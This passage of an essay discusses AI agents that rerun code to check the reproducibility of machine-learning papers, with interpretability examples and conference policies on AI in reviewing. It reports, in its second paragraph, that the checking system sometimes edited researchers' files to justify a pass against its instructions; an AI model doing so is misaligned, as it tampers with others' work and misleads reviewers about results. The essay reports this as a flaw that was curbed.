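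More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but a problem as minor as a missing software package counted as a failure. AI agents produced two-thirds of the projects, so the figure is weak evidence about conference papers.

The 51 extra failures also call for some caution. The system ran each evaluation three times and recorded a pass only if all three runs passed. If each run had an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound item, this rule would raise the rate of wrongful failures to 14%. The experts rated the system's assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, so most of the extra failures are probably real. But the experts were three of the paper's own authors, and only one judged each project. In early tests, the system also sometimes edited the researchers' files to justify a pass, against its instructions. Stricter prompts and restrictions on file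 access mostly prevented this.

Routine checks of this kind would make careless or selective reporting riskier. An agent could check the student's worked application by removing her largest-city latent again and testing whether the same explanation predicts another model's errors. If authors had to submit their original plans and logs, the agent might also notice that she had tried currencies and rivers first. However, an SAE variant with tidy code and honestly reported reconstruction errors could pass every check even if nobody learned anything about a model from it. Running the code would improve the evidence behind both methods and findings, but it wouldn't change which of them reviewers value. It could even favour variants slightly, because standard training code is easier to rerun than a long investigation of one model.

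Conferences would have to require code and allow agents to examine it. The system took about an hour to check a human-written project, compared with more than three hours for an expert, so the time is manageable. The rules on AI in reviewing are a bigger obstacle. According to Sokolov and Kogan, NeurIPS bars reviewers from using language models outside one opt-in experiment, ICLR allows it if they disclose it, and ICML assigned each reviewer to either a strict or a permissive policy. Whatever the conference allows, authors can run such a check on their own work before they submit it. Reviewers would still have to decide whether the question was worth asking, and the experts in the trial found 20 failures that the system missed.
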